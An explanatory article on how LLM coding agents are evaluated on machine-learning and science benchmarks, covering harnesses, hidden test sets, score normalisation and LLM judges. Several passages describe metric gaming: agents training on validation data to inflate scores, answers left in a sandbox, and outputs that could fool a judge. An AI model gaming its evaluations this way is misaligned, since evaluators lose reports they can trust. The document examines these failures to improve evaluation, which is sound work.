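# Evaluating LLM agents that write code to run scientific experiments

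## What a code-writing research agent is and what an evaluation of it consists of

A code-writing research agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a software loop that lets it write a program, run the program as an experiment, read the result and try again. For example, an agent given a set of labelled photographs and a weak image classifier might rewrite the training script a dozen times in an afternoon and submit the best classifier it found. An evaluation sets what information the agent has, which tools it can use and how long it may work, and then measures what it submits.

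Most of these evaluations use machine-learning tasks because experiments in that field are fairly short, run on a computer and produce a clear numerical result, yet still let the agent execute code of any complexity. Huang, Vora and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, which introduced one of the first such evaluations.

People use the resulting scores to support large claims. *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 competitions from the data-science site Kaggle, has been proposed as a measure of model autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) bases its argument on scores from four benchmarks, one of them a 22-competition subset of MLE-bench. Such scores can easily mislead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published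 an early comparison of agents with 61 human experts in its *AI R D Evaluation Report*. The agents beat the experts with two hours per task, but with eight hours the experts overtook the best agent scores. Quoting only one of these findings could therefore support an argument either for or against the arrival of automated AI research.

### The agent loop

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that is typical of current agents. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, in this case with one graphics processor (GPU) and the usual programming libraries. The LLM first receives a prompt containing the task description, the available data and the required answer format. It replies with plain text or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to read or write a file, fetch a web page or run a terminal command. A program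 carries out the request in the sandbox and appends the output to the conversation. The LLM then receives the whole conversation, including the new output, and generates its next reply.

If the agent writes a training script that crashes, the LLM reads the error message and can then edit the faulty line and run the script again. One such cycle of running, reading and revising is a debugging iteration. If the script works, it outputs a score, and the LLM can guess what would raise the score and change the code to try it. Both cases involve the same steps, so an agent that spends most of its time fixing bugs can look as active as one that is doing experiments.

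The agent submits its answer by calling a finish tool. If it uses up its budget before submitting, the harness stops it. A run is everything from the prompt to the submission or cutoff. Wiedmann and colleagues do not score runs that end without a submission, and they separately report the completion rate, which is the share of runs that submitted in time.

### Model, harness and agent

The LLM by itself is called the backbone model. It has no memory from one call to the next and cannot act. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, passes on the tool calls, and manages how much of a long conversation the model sees. It also did the cutting off described above. The agent is the model and harness together. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents in this sense, though published comparisons often list only the model.

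That habit hides how much scores can depend on the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, where it scores 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results in which agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. The range narrows to between 73.2% and 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, but the 9.5-point gap for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro is a reason to doubt that harnesses stop mattering as models improve.

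Controlled comparisons are better evidence of a harness's effect than collected scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 terminal tasks and found that each harness had a characteristic way of failing, largely regardless of the model. Runs in OpenCode tended to idle until they timed out, while runs in OpenHands tended to hit the turn limit.

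Those are software tasks. For scientific work, the most thorough comparison is by Wiedmann and colleagues, whose agents had to find and run published specialist models in astrophysics and genomics, for instance to estimate from an image how far away a galaxy is. They tested every combination of backbone model size, time limit, information in the prompt and two other settings. On all three tasks where they could compute effects, the information in the prompt had the largest effect, ahead of model size. When they swapped in Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect, so the ranking does not carry over from model to model. A score therefore describes a model together with its harness, prompt and time limit, and quoting it as a property of the model is safe only when everything else stayed fixed.

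### From single completions to coding sessions

In 2023, Huang and colleagues built an agent that chose from a short list of actions. Its full history would not fit in the prompt, so a program rebuilt the prompt at every step from a few recent replies and a running summary. The published version of their benchmark, *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), has 13 tasks. The best agent, built on Claude 3 Opus, had an average success rate of 37.5%. Success rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on some Kaggle challenges that probably postdated the model's training.

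Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, aimed at whole papers and put an outer program in charge. It started from a code template that trained a small model within minutes. A coding assistant called Aider edited the template to test an idea, and the outer program ran the result. If the code failed or took too long, the program returned the error to Aider for up to four further attempts. After each experiment Aider took notes and planned the next, for up to five rounds, and then wrote the paper. The cost was under $15 per paper, and the grader was another LLM acting as peer reviewer. (CodeScientist, a system from 2025, also ran its experiments from an outer program.)

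A later version needs no template and searches over a tree of code variants. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One passed peer review, scoring above the average acceptance threshold. However, the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The team's own reviewers thought that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

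The outer program existed because a single LLM reply cannot run the code it contains, look at the data or react to an error. Developers now train models to use tools, so a model with direct access to files and a shell can do all of this itself in one long session. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared the two setups on 29 MLE-bench tasks, with six hours and the same hardware for both. In the older setup, the model received a summary of the data, wrote a complete script in one reply and got the error trace back if the script crashed. In the newer one, it started in a directory with the data and could explore, run code and debug freely. Strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better in the newer setup, and no other harness change tested had as large an effect. The study also found that elaborate harnesses gave strong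 models no advantage over a minimal one.

The change makes agents harder to test. In The AI Scientist, a setting in the outer program limited the agent to four further attempts. Inside a coding session, the agent can debug any number of times and open any file in the sandbox, including any answers left there.

### One task carried through an evaluation

One of the problems in MLAgentBench uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The *task* is to improve a simple image classifier by more than 10% within ten epochs (passes through the training data) and save the new model's predictions for the test images in a file called submission.csv.

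The *information* consists of the task description, a starter script called train.py and the data. Evaluators can provide more, as at the top level in the study by Wiedmann and colleagues, where the prompt contains a full recipe for the task. The *tools* let the agent read, write, copy and edit files, run any Python script and declare a final answer. The *budget* was 50 actions for agents built on Claude-1 and 30 for those built on GPT-4, whose calls cost more. The test conditions therefore differed slightly, in Claude-1's favour.

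The *baseline* is the accuracy of the classifier as supplied. In one run that Huang and colleagues report, an agent built on Claude-1 measured it at 52.53% after five epochs. The agent then raised the learning rate, which made the result much worse. It added dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training, and got 49.34%. Next it enlarged the network's layers and got 64.31%, then saved its predictions and submitted.

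The *grader* is a script that computes the accuracy of submission.csv and compares it with the baseline. If the computed accuracy matches the agent's own figure, the run is a success whether "10%" means percentage points or a relative improvement, since the gain is almost 12 percentage points, or 22% of the baseline. The last component is the *number of runs*, which matters because the same agent will do different things each time it attempts the same task. Huang and colleagues made 25 runs per task with Claude-1 and eight with GPT-4, and reported the share that succeeded. With eight runs, one lucky success raises the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

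*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts under tighter rules. Its agents also start from a script called train.py, but the evaluation script is locked, internet access is forbidden, and each run is limited to between 40 and 120 minutes on one GPU. Every agent gets five runs per task. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class image task, the baseline is 34.3%, and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 69.0%.

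### Validation data, test data and the hidden test set

The Claude-1 agent's notes label its accuracies as test accuracies, which means it chose among its models using the data meant for the final evaluation. Standard practice uses three separate sets: training data to fit a model, validation data to compare versions and choose one, and test data to score the chosen version once. A hidden test set is stricter, because the agent sees neither its labels nor any score computed from it until the run is over.

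The separation matters because every validation score contains some luck, and picking the highest score favors models that got lucky. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 64%, and each is scored on 1,000 validation images. Their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the best would score about 68% if the errors were independent. Errors rarely are, since models tend to fail on the same images, so the real effect is smaller. The effect grows with the number of versions tried, and an agent can try hundreds overnight, which few human researchers manage.

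A theorem puts a ceiling on the damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use it in this form: if the feedback from *n* validation examples can steer the agent to at most *M* different final models, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|\text{validation error} - \text{true error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all of them at once. *M* depends on how much the agent learns about the validation data. Suppose it hears only whether each of 50 models beats the best so far, and stops after seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the bound is then about 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the last. An agent that can read the validation examples themselves has no useful ceiling.

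Bertran and colleagues let Claude-based agents work on eight datasets for up to several hundred iterations, with validation scores as their only feedback, and found no overfitting. Accuracy on unseen data kept pace with validation accuracy. They then gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than performance on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The second set-up was deliberately extreme, with smaller validation sets or corrupted labels in several tasks, so the results show that agents can overfit in this way but give little indication of how often they do.

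Some of what earlier researchers called overfitting was probably bad measurement. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) first let their agent draw its own validation splits and report its own scores on MLE-bench tasks. Its average rank against human competitors was the 57th percentile after 24 hours and the 56th after 72 hours. They then fixed the splits in advance, hid the labels and scored the work outside the agent's environment. The average rank rose to the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Choosing the final model with untouched data was barely better than choosing it with the data that had guided the search, which is evidence against memorisation. The team attributes the apparent overfitting to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code, including a bug that produced perfect validation scores. Because they changed several things at once, the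 experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Even a careful agent will not always submit its best model, so Brilliantov and colleagues report results under two selection methods. Self-selection takes the submission with the best validation score, and oracle selection takes the one that did best on the hidden test set. In one comparison, self-selection averaged the 66.5th percentile and oracle selection the 69.3rd. The oracle result is an upper bound, since the agent cannot know which submission did best on the test set.

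The data behind a published score is worth checking. In 1GC-7RC, four of the seven tasks, including TinyImageNet, take their final score from validation data. The TinyImageNet score rose from 34.3% to 69.0%. That gain is far too large to come from selecting whatever happened to score well on the validation data, but an agent could produce it by training on the validation images.

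## Choosing tasks in which the agent must beat a score

In the CIFAR-10 task described above, an agent succeeds if its classifier beats the supplied one by 10%. To build such a task, the evaluator chooses a dataset, a metric, the starting code, a hidden test set and a score to beat. The source of that score largely determines what a success means.

### Where the score to beat comes from

MLE-bench awards an agent a bronze, silver or gold medal if its score would have earned that medal on the human leaderboard of the original Kaggle competition. A medal therefore shows how the agent compares with the people who entered that competition, and some competitions attracted far stronger entrants than others.

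Other evaluators use the best result in the scientific literature as the score to beat. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) and *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) do this, and *NatureBench* (2026) does the same for the natural sciences, with papers from the Nature family of journals. An agent that beats such a score has outdone specialists on their own problem. The comparison may be unfair, however, because the specialists may have used different hardware or prepared the data differently. Garikaparthi and colleagues checked for this by putting each paper's method back into the code, and they got close to the published scores.

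*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by rerunning the original authors' code in its own setup. This matters most when the metric is speed, since the running time on one graphics card is a poor guide to the running time on another.

Kampa and colleagues report how much the agent improves on the starter script in 1GC-7RC, which has no pass mark. The result therefore depends heavily on how good that script was.

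| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Limit per run | Score to beat | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Task description and data | 24 hours | Kaggle medal cut-offs | *MLEvolve* (2026) |
| AIRS-Bench | Description, data and scoring script | 24 hours | Published best | Lupidi and colleagues |
| ResearchGym | A paper's code without its new method | 12 hours and $10, or 24 hours and $20 | Published result | Garikaparthi and colleagues |
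| 1GC-7RC | A working training script | 40 to 120 minutes | The script's own score | Kampa and colleagues |
| NatureBench | Description and data | 4 hours | Published best | *NatureBench* |
| FrontierCS 2 | A paper's code without its new method | 5 hours | The authors' code, run again | Mang and colleagues |

### Medals on MLE-bench

OpenAI chose the 75 competitions from 586 candidates. According to *MLEvolve*, an experienced engineer could solve 22 of them in under two hours and 38 in two to ten hours, while the other 15 would take longer. OpenAI made its own split of each competition's data, so an agent's medal is based on different test examples from the ones used to rank the human competitors.

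Medals are a coarse measure. In *MLE-World* (2026), runs on 17 of the tasks produced 31 gold medals, but 17 of the medals came from a single competition with a small leaderboard. Twelve tasks never produced a gold medal. One method led another by 9.8 points in gold medal rate but trailed it by 4.4 points in average percentile. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), models won medals in only one or two competitions, so the medal count stayed flat however much they improved on the others.

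Medals work better with more tasks. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs by 27 models on 74 of the competitions. Medals separated the top ten models into four statistically distinct groups, compared with three for a finer-grained score. Of those runs, 10.8% beat the gold-medal threshold. Several recent studies report percentiles instead of medals.

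Some medal counts reflect the development effort more than the agent's ability. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) counts the best medal ever recorded on each of the 22 easiest tasks, and its developers could see the grades while improving the system. The paper warns that this count does not estimate what the agent would achieve in one attempt. In *Praxist* (2026), the developers discarded the best attempt and the work that led to it on nine of the 75 tasks, and substituted a clean submission. The medal dropped on four of those tasks.

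### Scores relative to a published result

AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. In one of them, the agent must write code that solves mathematical word problems, and the published best accuracy is 94.2%. The agent gets no working solution to start from. To average over tasks with different metrics, Lupidi and colleagues first transform each raw score *s* by its distance from a perfect score:

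$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}|s - s_{\text{perfect}}|, \qquad \text{normalised score} = \frac{\phi(s_{\text{agent}}) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s_{\text{published}}) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}$$

Going from 90% to 99% accuracy then counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, since both remove nine-tenths of the remaining errors. If the worst run on the word problems got 50% and an agent got 90%, the agent's normalised score is 0.75, compared with 0.90 on a linear scale. The worst run by any agent sets the zero point, so if another agent had scored 0%, the same 90% would give a normalised score of 0.81. Comparing normalised scores from studies that tested different agents is therefore unsafe.

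The 14 agents averaged 0.24. At least one run beat the published result on only four of the 20 tasks. The agents used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so these scores are weak evidence of how agents using current models would perform.

ResearchGym has five tasks, which Garikaparthi and colleagues built from 2025 conference papers. They divided the tasks into 39 sub-tasks, usually one per dataset or setting. Their normalisation is simpler. It divides the agent's score by the published score, so 1 means a tie with the paper. But the agent also receives the paper's baselines as working code, and these are often nearly as good as the new method. One task is to match pictures with captions, and its metric is the percentage of searches that put the right match first:

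| | Finding the caption | Finding the picture | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 63.35 | 70.30 | 1 |
| Supplied baseline | 60.65 | 69.90 | 0.976 |
| Best of three agent runs | 58.95 | 70.00 | 0.963 |

The agent's score is the average of 58.95/63.35 and 70.00/70.30, or 0.963. The agent would have scored higher by submitting the baseline unchanged, even though 0.963 looks close to the state of the art. A scale that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the published method would give it −0.63 for captions and 0.25 for pictures, an average of −0.19. But the baseline and the published method are only 0.4 points apart on pictures, so on this scale a gain of 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, adds 0.25 to the picture score.

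Garikaparthi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and separately report how often the agent beat the baseline. An agent built on GPT-5 beat it in one of 15 runs. That run, on explaining the predictions of time-series models, scored 1.07, with one metric 27% above the published result and the other 13% below it. The newest agent they tested, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 0.62 over the five tasks and produced valid results on 63% of sub-tasks. The GPT-5 agent averaged 0.39 and produced valid results on 26.5% of sub-tasks, with half the time and money.

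*NatureBench* has 90 tasks, in fields such as protein biology and molecular design, and uses a relative gap. For a metric where higher is better,

$$g = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{published score}}{|\text{published score}|}$$

and the sign flips where lower is better. An agent matches the paper if *g* is at least 0 and surpasses it if *g* is above 0.1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve agents, matching the paper on 47.8% of tasks and surpassing it on 17.8%.

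The second figure is partly a result of the formula. If the published accuracy is 0.95, a perfect agent gets *g* = 0.053, so no agent can count as surpassing that paper. On relational-reasoning tasks, ten of the twelve agents matched the paper 60% of the time and none surpassed it, as such a ceiling would produce. With error metrics, *g* can instead become very negative. An agent with an error of 0.2 against a published 0.02 gets *g* = −9, and a few results like that explain how Opus 4.7 can have a median gap of −0.007 and a mean of −4.54. The match rate avoids both problems.

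The agent can also submit as often as it likes during a run, and the evaluator returns its score on the test data each time. The test set is therefore not hidden by the definition in the previous section, and some of the matches may be partly due to picking the luckiest submission.

### Training from scratch in 1GC-7RC

The seven tasks in 1GC-7RC range from language modelling to predicting whether a molecule inhibits HIV. The agent may not use pretrained models, except on one image task, so it can't score well by downloading a strong model and adjusting it slightly. Kampa and colleagues compute the agent's percentage improvement over each task's starter script and average the seven results. In their April 2026 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 improved on the scripts by 30.2% on average, and three other agents came within about two percentage points. The lowest average was 18.8%.

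These averages depend heavily on one weak baseline. The TinyImageNet starter script trains for only five epochs, and Opus 4.7 doubled its accuracy. That task alone accounts for almost half of the agent's total. On electricity time series, the supplied method was already close to the best published one, and the improvement was 2%. A real advance in forecasting would barely change an agent's average.

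### Beating the authors' code in FrontierCS 2

Mang and colleagues build nearly all of their 48 tasks by removing the code that implements a paper's contribution and leaving the rest of the program intact. In one task, the missing code implements a method for generating video faster. The function names remain, and other parts of the program still call them, but the agent has to write the function bodies. To pass, its version must take at most 0.96 times as long as the paper's version on every test clip, with picture quality within narrow margins of that version's.

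During the run, the agent can submit any number of versions and gets a score on a development set for each. At the end it picks one version, and only that version runs on the final test, which includes cases the agent has never seen. Unlike *NatureBench*, this setup keeps the final test hidden, and it makes choosing the right version part of the task.

Claude Opus 5.5 ran each task once and passed 58% of them. The other eleven agents each passed fewer than half of their runs, and on 16 of the tasks, no agent passed. The pass rule is strict, so an agent can make progress on a task and still fail it. On the video task, GPT-6 Astra's code was faster than the authors' code on every clip and gave better pictures on average, but it failed because two clips missed the quality margin. Most runs with a higher combined score than the authors' failed in this way.

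### Old data, broken files and saturated scores

Kaggle competitions have been public for years, so a model may have learned about their solutions in training. To avoid this, Garikaparthi and colleagues use papers from 2025, limit web search to pages from before October 2024, and block 160 web addresses related to the papers. This approach works only for models trained before the papers came out, which rules out many models released in 2026. Mang and colleagues cut off the internet and require the agent to do better than the published code, so remembering that code is not enough. They also keep more than 100 further tasks private.

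Knowing the published method may help an agent less than one would expect. When *NatureBench* gave Claude Opus 4.6 the source papers and told it to reproduce their methods, the model came within 5% of the published score on only 30 of the 90 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 5% on 21 tasks, 16 of which were among Opus's 30, so neither agent confirmed the published score on the other 55. These results somewhat ease the worry that agents score well because they saw the papers in training, but they raise doubt about whether the published scores can be reached on every task. *NatureBench* attributes the failures to the agents and the four-hour limit, not to faulty tasks.

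Faulty tasks are common enough that evaluators have to look for them. The same exercise led the *NatureBench* team to drop 45 other tasks and repair 17. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the files for four MLE-bench tasks. In one, on locating smartphones, they deleted logs from the reference positioning system and kept only the phone logs that Kaggle provides. The maintainers of MLE-bench had already documented all four faults, but evaluators who miss that documentation will test agents on the broken versions. Kaggle has also permanently closed two of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, so their official data are no longer available.

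A benchmark is saturated when the best agents all pass and it no longer separates them. Dong and colleagues argue that much of this problem comes from pass/fail scoring, though the usual response is to write harder tasks. In their analysis of ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests whose scores have no upper limit, the top ten models fall into three distinct groups by contest score. If a pass means beating the median human, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten become indistinguishable. Raising the threshold to the winner's score separates the newest models again, but 89% of the models from before 2026 then pass none of the contests.

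They propose giving credit beyond the threshold. For a quantity *J* such as speed, the score is

$$\frac{\log(J_{\text{agent}}/J_{\text{baseline}})}{\log(J_{\text{reference}}/J_{\text{baseline}})}$$

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. If an expert made a program four times faster and the agent made it eight times faster, the agent scores 1.5. The gain is largest where most agents already pass. On MLE-bench, where they don't, the extra detail slightly blurred the ranking.

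### Engineering skill and new ideas

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *FML-bench* that Kaggle-style tasks reward careful engineering, such as preparing data and tuning standard models, more than research. Their benchmark has eight tasks on fundamental problems, such as learning from few examples, and also measures how varied an agent's attempts are. Their main performance figure uses oracle selection, so it is an upper bound.

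Agents can beat a score without a new idea even when the tasks come from research papers. On *NatureBench*, 45.5% of valid successes came from turning a scientific problem into a familiar prediction problem, which may be good science but is rarely a new idea. Kampa and colleagues see a "creativity gap" in their results. On five of their seven tasks, the winner led because of one unusual trick that no other agent found. On the electricity task, for example, Kimi K2.6 kept the simple supplied model and changed how training penalised errors.

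Agents can also score low on these tasks because they fail at engineering, so a low score is weak evidence about whether they can think of good ideas. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave an agent a short description of the withheld method's main idea. On the two tasks where it got a working version running, it still scored below the baselines. On another, its code for generating extra training data never produced any, and the agent didn't notice.

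Evaluators disagree about whether to give agents a baseline. Zou and colleagues supply one so that a sound idea doesn't fail because of a coding mistake, while Lupidi and colleagues withhold it to encourage original approaches. ResearchGym provides some support for withholding it, because its agents tended to settle early on one approach, often influenced by the baseline code. In more than 20 runs on one task, every method followed the same template.

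A score can also fail to reflect an agent's good idea. One FrontierCS 2 task involves looking up a database entry without revealing which one. The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a long list of values in each reply with two checksums, a technique from disk storage, and shrank the messages far more than any other passing agent. GPT-6.1 Sol shrank them much less but scored slightly higher. Mang and colleagues discovered Muse Wonder's idea only by reading the code.

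### How AI developers used these tasks in 2026

Anthropic tests each new model internally by having it make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speed-up rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A test like this has no pass mark to saturate, but it covers one narrow and easily measured part of AI research.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It based this on internal research tasks, monitoring for faster progress, and a survey of staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review cites earlier work on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It adds that AI could speed up research substantially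 before automating all of it, a possibility Anthropic's argument left out.

Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's most concrete task-based evaluations had begun to "saturate" by August, which made the company less confident in its judgement. Comparing a company's models over time is also difficult. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, from seven developers. They found that only a third of the agent results on a typical card were comparable with those for the same developer's previous flagship.

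Developers therefore also look at what happens inside their own companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The August report estimated that AI sped up research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, giving a central estimate just below two and adding that exceeding it seemed plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

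The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks conducting interviews and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

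The 1.9 figure still comes from benchmarks, through Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by estimating how hard each one is and how capable each model is. New tests can replace saturated ones, but the result depends on how the analyst combines them. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Outsiders can't settle which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the finding extends to messier research.

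## Choosing tasks in which the agent must reproduce or replicate a published result

An evaluator can also give the agent a paper and require it to reproduce the published result. The agent gets no extra credit for beating that result.

The difficulty of these tasks depends on what the agent receives besides the paper. In reproduction, the agent has the original code and data, so it only has to install the right libraries, run the right command and read off the right number. Replication gives it the paper alone, so it has to write all the code itself and, in some fields, find new data as well. Researchers use the two words inconsistently, so the list of materials supplied to the agent is a better guide to what a benchmark tests than the benchmark's name.

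CORE-Bench (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can reproduce results by rerunning the code released with 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, and answering questions about the output. The best agent at first solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Kapoor declared the benchmark solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% in the benchmark's own harness and 78% in Claude Code, or 95% after the team corrected grading mistakes by hand. The strongest agents can therefore reliably rerun well-packaged code, but most published code is messier than the code in CORE-Bench, which came from a site that hosts code in runnable form.

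### Removing code one function at a time

Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025), in *From Reproduction to Replication*, built a benchmark called AutoExperiment that covers part of the range between the two extremes. They chose four machine-learning papers that other researchers had already replicated, and ran the original code to confirm the results. They then picked out 85 functions that the experiments could not run without, averaging 26 lines each. Of these, 23 come from a paper on getting image generators to depict a wider range of people.

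For each task, Kim and colleagues delete the contents of one or more of these functions. The agent receives the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with all its numerical results removed. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment, and report the numbers. It passes only if every number is within 5% of what the original code produces. Each run is limited to 30 minutes, 50 actions, and $1 of spending on the backbone model.

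| Backbone model | Pass rate, one function removed | Pass rate, two removed | One-function rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% | 7.3% |

With five functions removed, most of the models passed almost no tasks. Most of the drop, which Kim and colleagues describe as precipitous, is what we would expect when an agent has to get more functions right. An agent that gets one function right 36.5% of the time would get two right 13.3% of the time if the successes were independent. The measured rates are a little lower, but each comes from fewer than 100 tasks, so for three of the four models the difference could easily be chance. Removing more functions also affects more experiments, so the average number of test cases rises from 6 to nearly 12, and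 the agent has to do the extra work in the same half hour.

Kim and colleagues also ran the GPT-4o agent without the paper. With one function missing, it passed 34.1% of the tasks, against 35.3% with the paper, a difference of one task in 85. The surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. With four functions missing, the agent without the paper passed none. So a task with one missing function mostly measures how well an agent completes code, and the paper starts to matter when more functions are missing. Even writing five missing functions is much less work than replication, since each of the four code repositories has between 14 and 33 removable functions and the rest of the program stays in place.

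The agents did much better with several attempts. On the tasks with one function missing, the GPT-4o agent passed 35.3% on the first attempt and 48.2% when any of five attempts counted, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 31.8% to 42.2%. The higher figures depend on an oracle to pick out a correct attempt. When the model chose among its own attempts, it achieved only part of the gain.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Claude Opus 5.5, which passed more than half of the FrontierCS 2 tasks, would probably complete most AutoExperiment tasks easily.

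### PaperBench and its rubric tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a project by OpenAI, uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent starts with no code. It receives a paper and a list of clarifications from the paper's authors, and it may browse the web but not open the authors' code. It submits a repository with a script called reproduce.sh, which the evaluators run on a fresh machine. Results that the agent saved during its session therefore don't count unless the script can generate them again.

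Almost no submission would replicate a whole paper, so a single pass mark would give nearly every agent zero. Starace and colleagues use a rubric instead. It has the shape of a tree, with the paper's overall contribution at the root and ever more specific requirements branching off from it. The requirements at the ends of the branches are called leaves, and there are 8,316 of them across the 20 papers. A grader marks each leaf 1 or 0. Every other point in the tree then gets the weighted average of the points directly below it:

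$$s_{\text{parent}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights reflect how important a requirement is, whatever its difficulty.

There are three types of leaf. A Code Development leaf is for source code that appears correct, an Execution leaf is for a step that ran, and a Result Match leaf is for output that agrees with the paper. Suppose a paper claims that a pruned language model, with many of its connections removed, stays as accurate as the full one. A very small rubric for it might have two branches, and an agent that wrote all the code but never trained the models would get these grades:

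| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method (weight 1) | Code removes the connections that the paper specifies | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment (weight 3) | Code trains and compares both models | Code Development | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment (weight 3) | Training ran on both datasets | Execution | 1 | 0 |
| Experiment (weight 3) | The pruned model is as accurate as the full one | Result Match | 2 | 0 |

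The method branch scores 1, and the experiment branch scores (1 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0)/4 = 0.25. The total is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/4, or about 44%, even though the agent never ran the experiment.

Something like this probably happened often in the first tests, where the agents' scripts ran for an average of five and a half minutes out of the 12 hours allowed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average score in the main set-up, 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. This comparison somewhat favours the people because it uses the best of three human attempts at each paper.

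### How well the automated judge agrees with people

Experts took tens of hours to grade one submission by hand, so Starace and colleagues used an LLM as the judge instead. For each leaf of the rubric, the judge receives the paper, the full rubric, the leaf's requirement and the ten files it ranked most relevant. Grading with o3-mini cost about $66 per submission.

To test the judge, the team graded partial replications of five papers by hand and compared the results leaf by leaf. The judge agreed with the human grade on 83% of leaves. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that were correct with the share of true passes it found, was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost more than twelve times as much.

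Whether five in six is good enough depends on the kind of error. Suppose the judge gets 17% of leaves wrong, regardless of what the right grade is, and all leaves have equal weight. A submission that deserves 20% would then score about 30%, and one that deserves 90% would score about 76%. The better submission would still score higher, but the gap would be a third smaller. If the judge is instead too generous, every score goes up, and an agent that writes plausible-looking code benefits the most. Starace and colleagues did not test the judge on submissions written to fool it. When grading a Result Match leaf, the judge receives the outputs and logs but not the source code, so a program that merely printed the paper's numbers could pass such leaves, though it would fail others.

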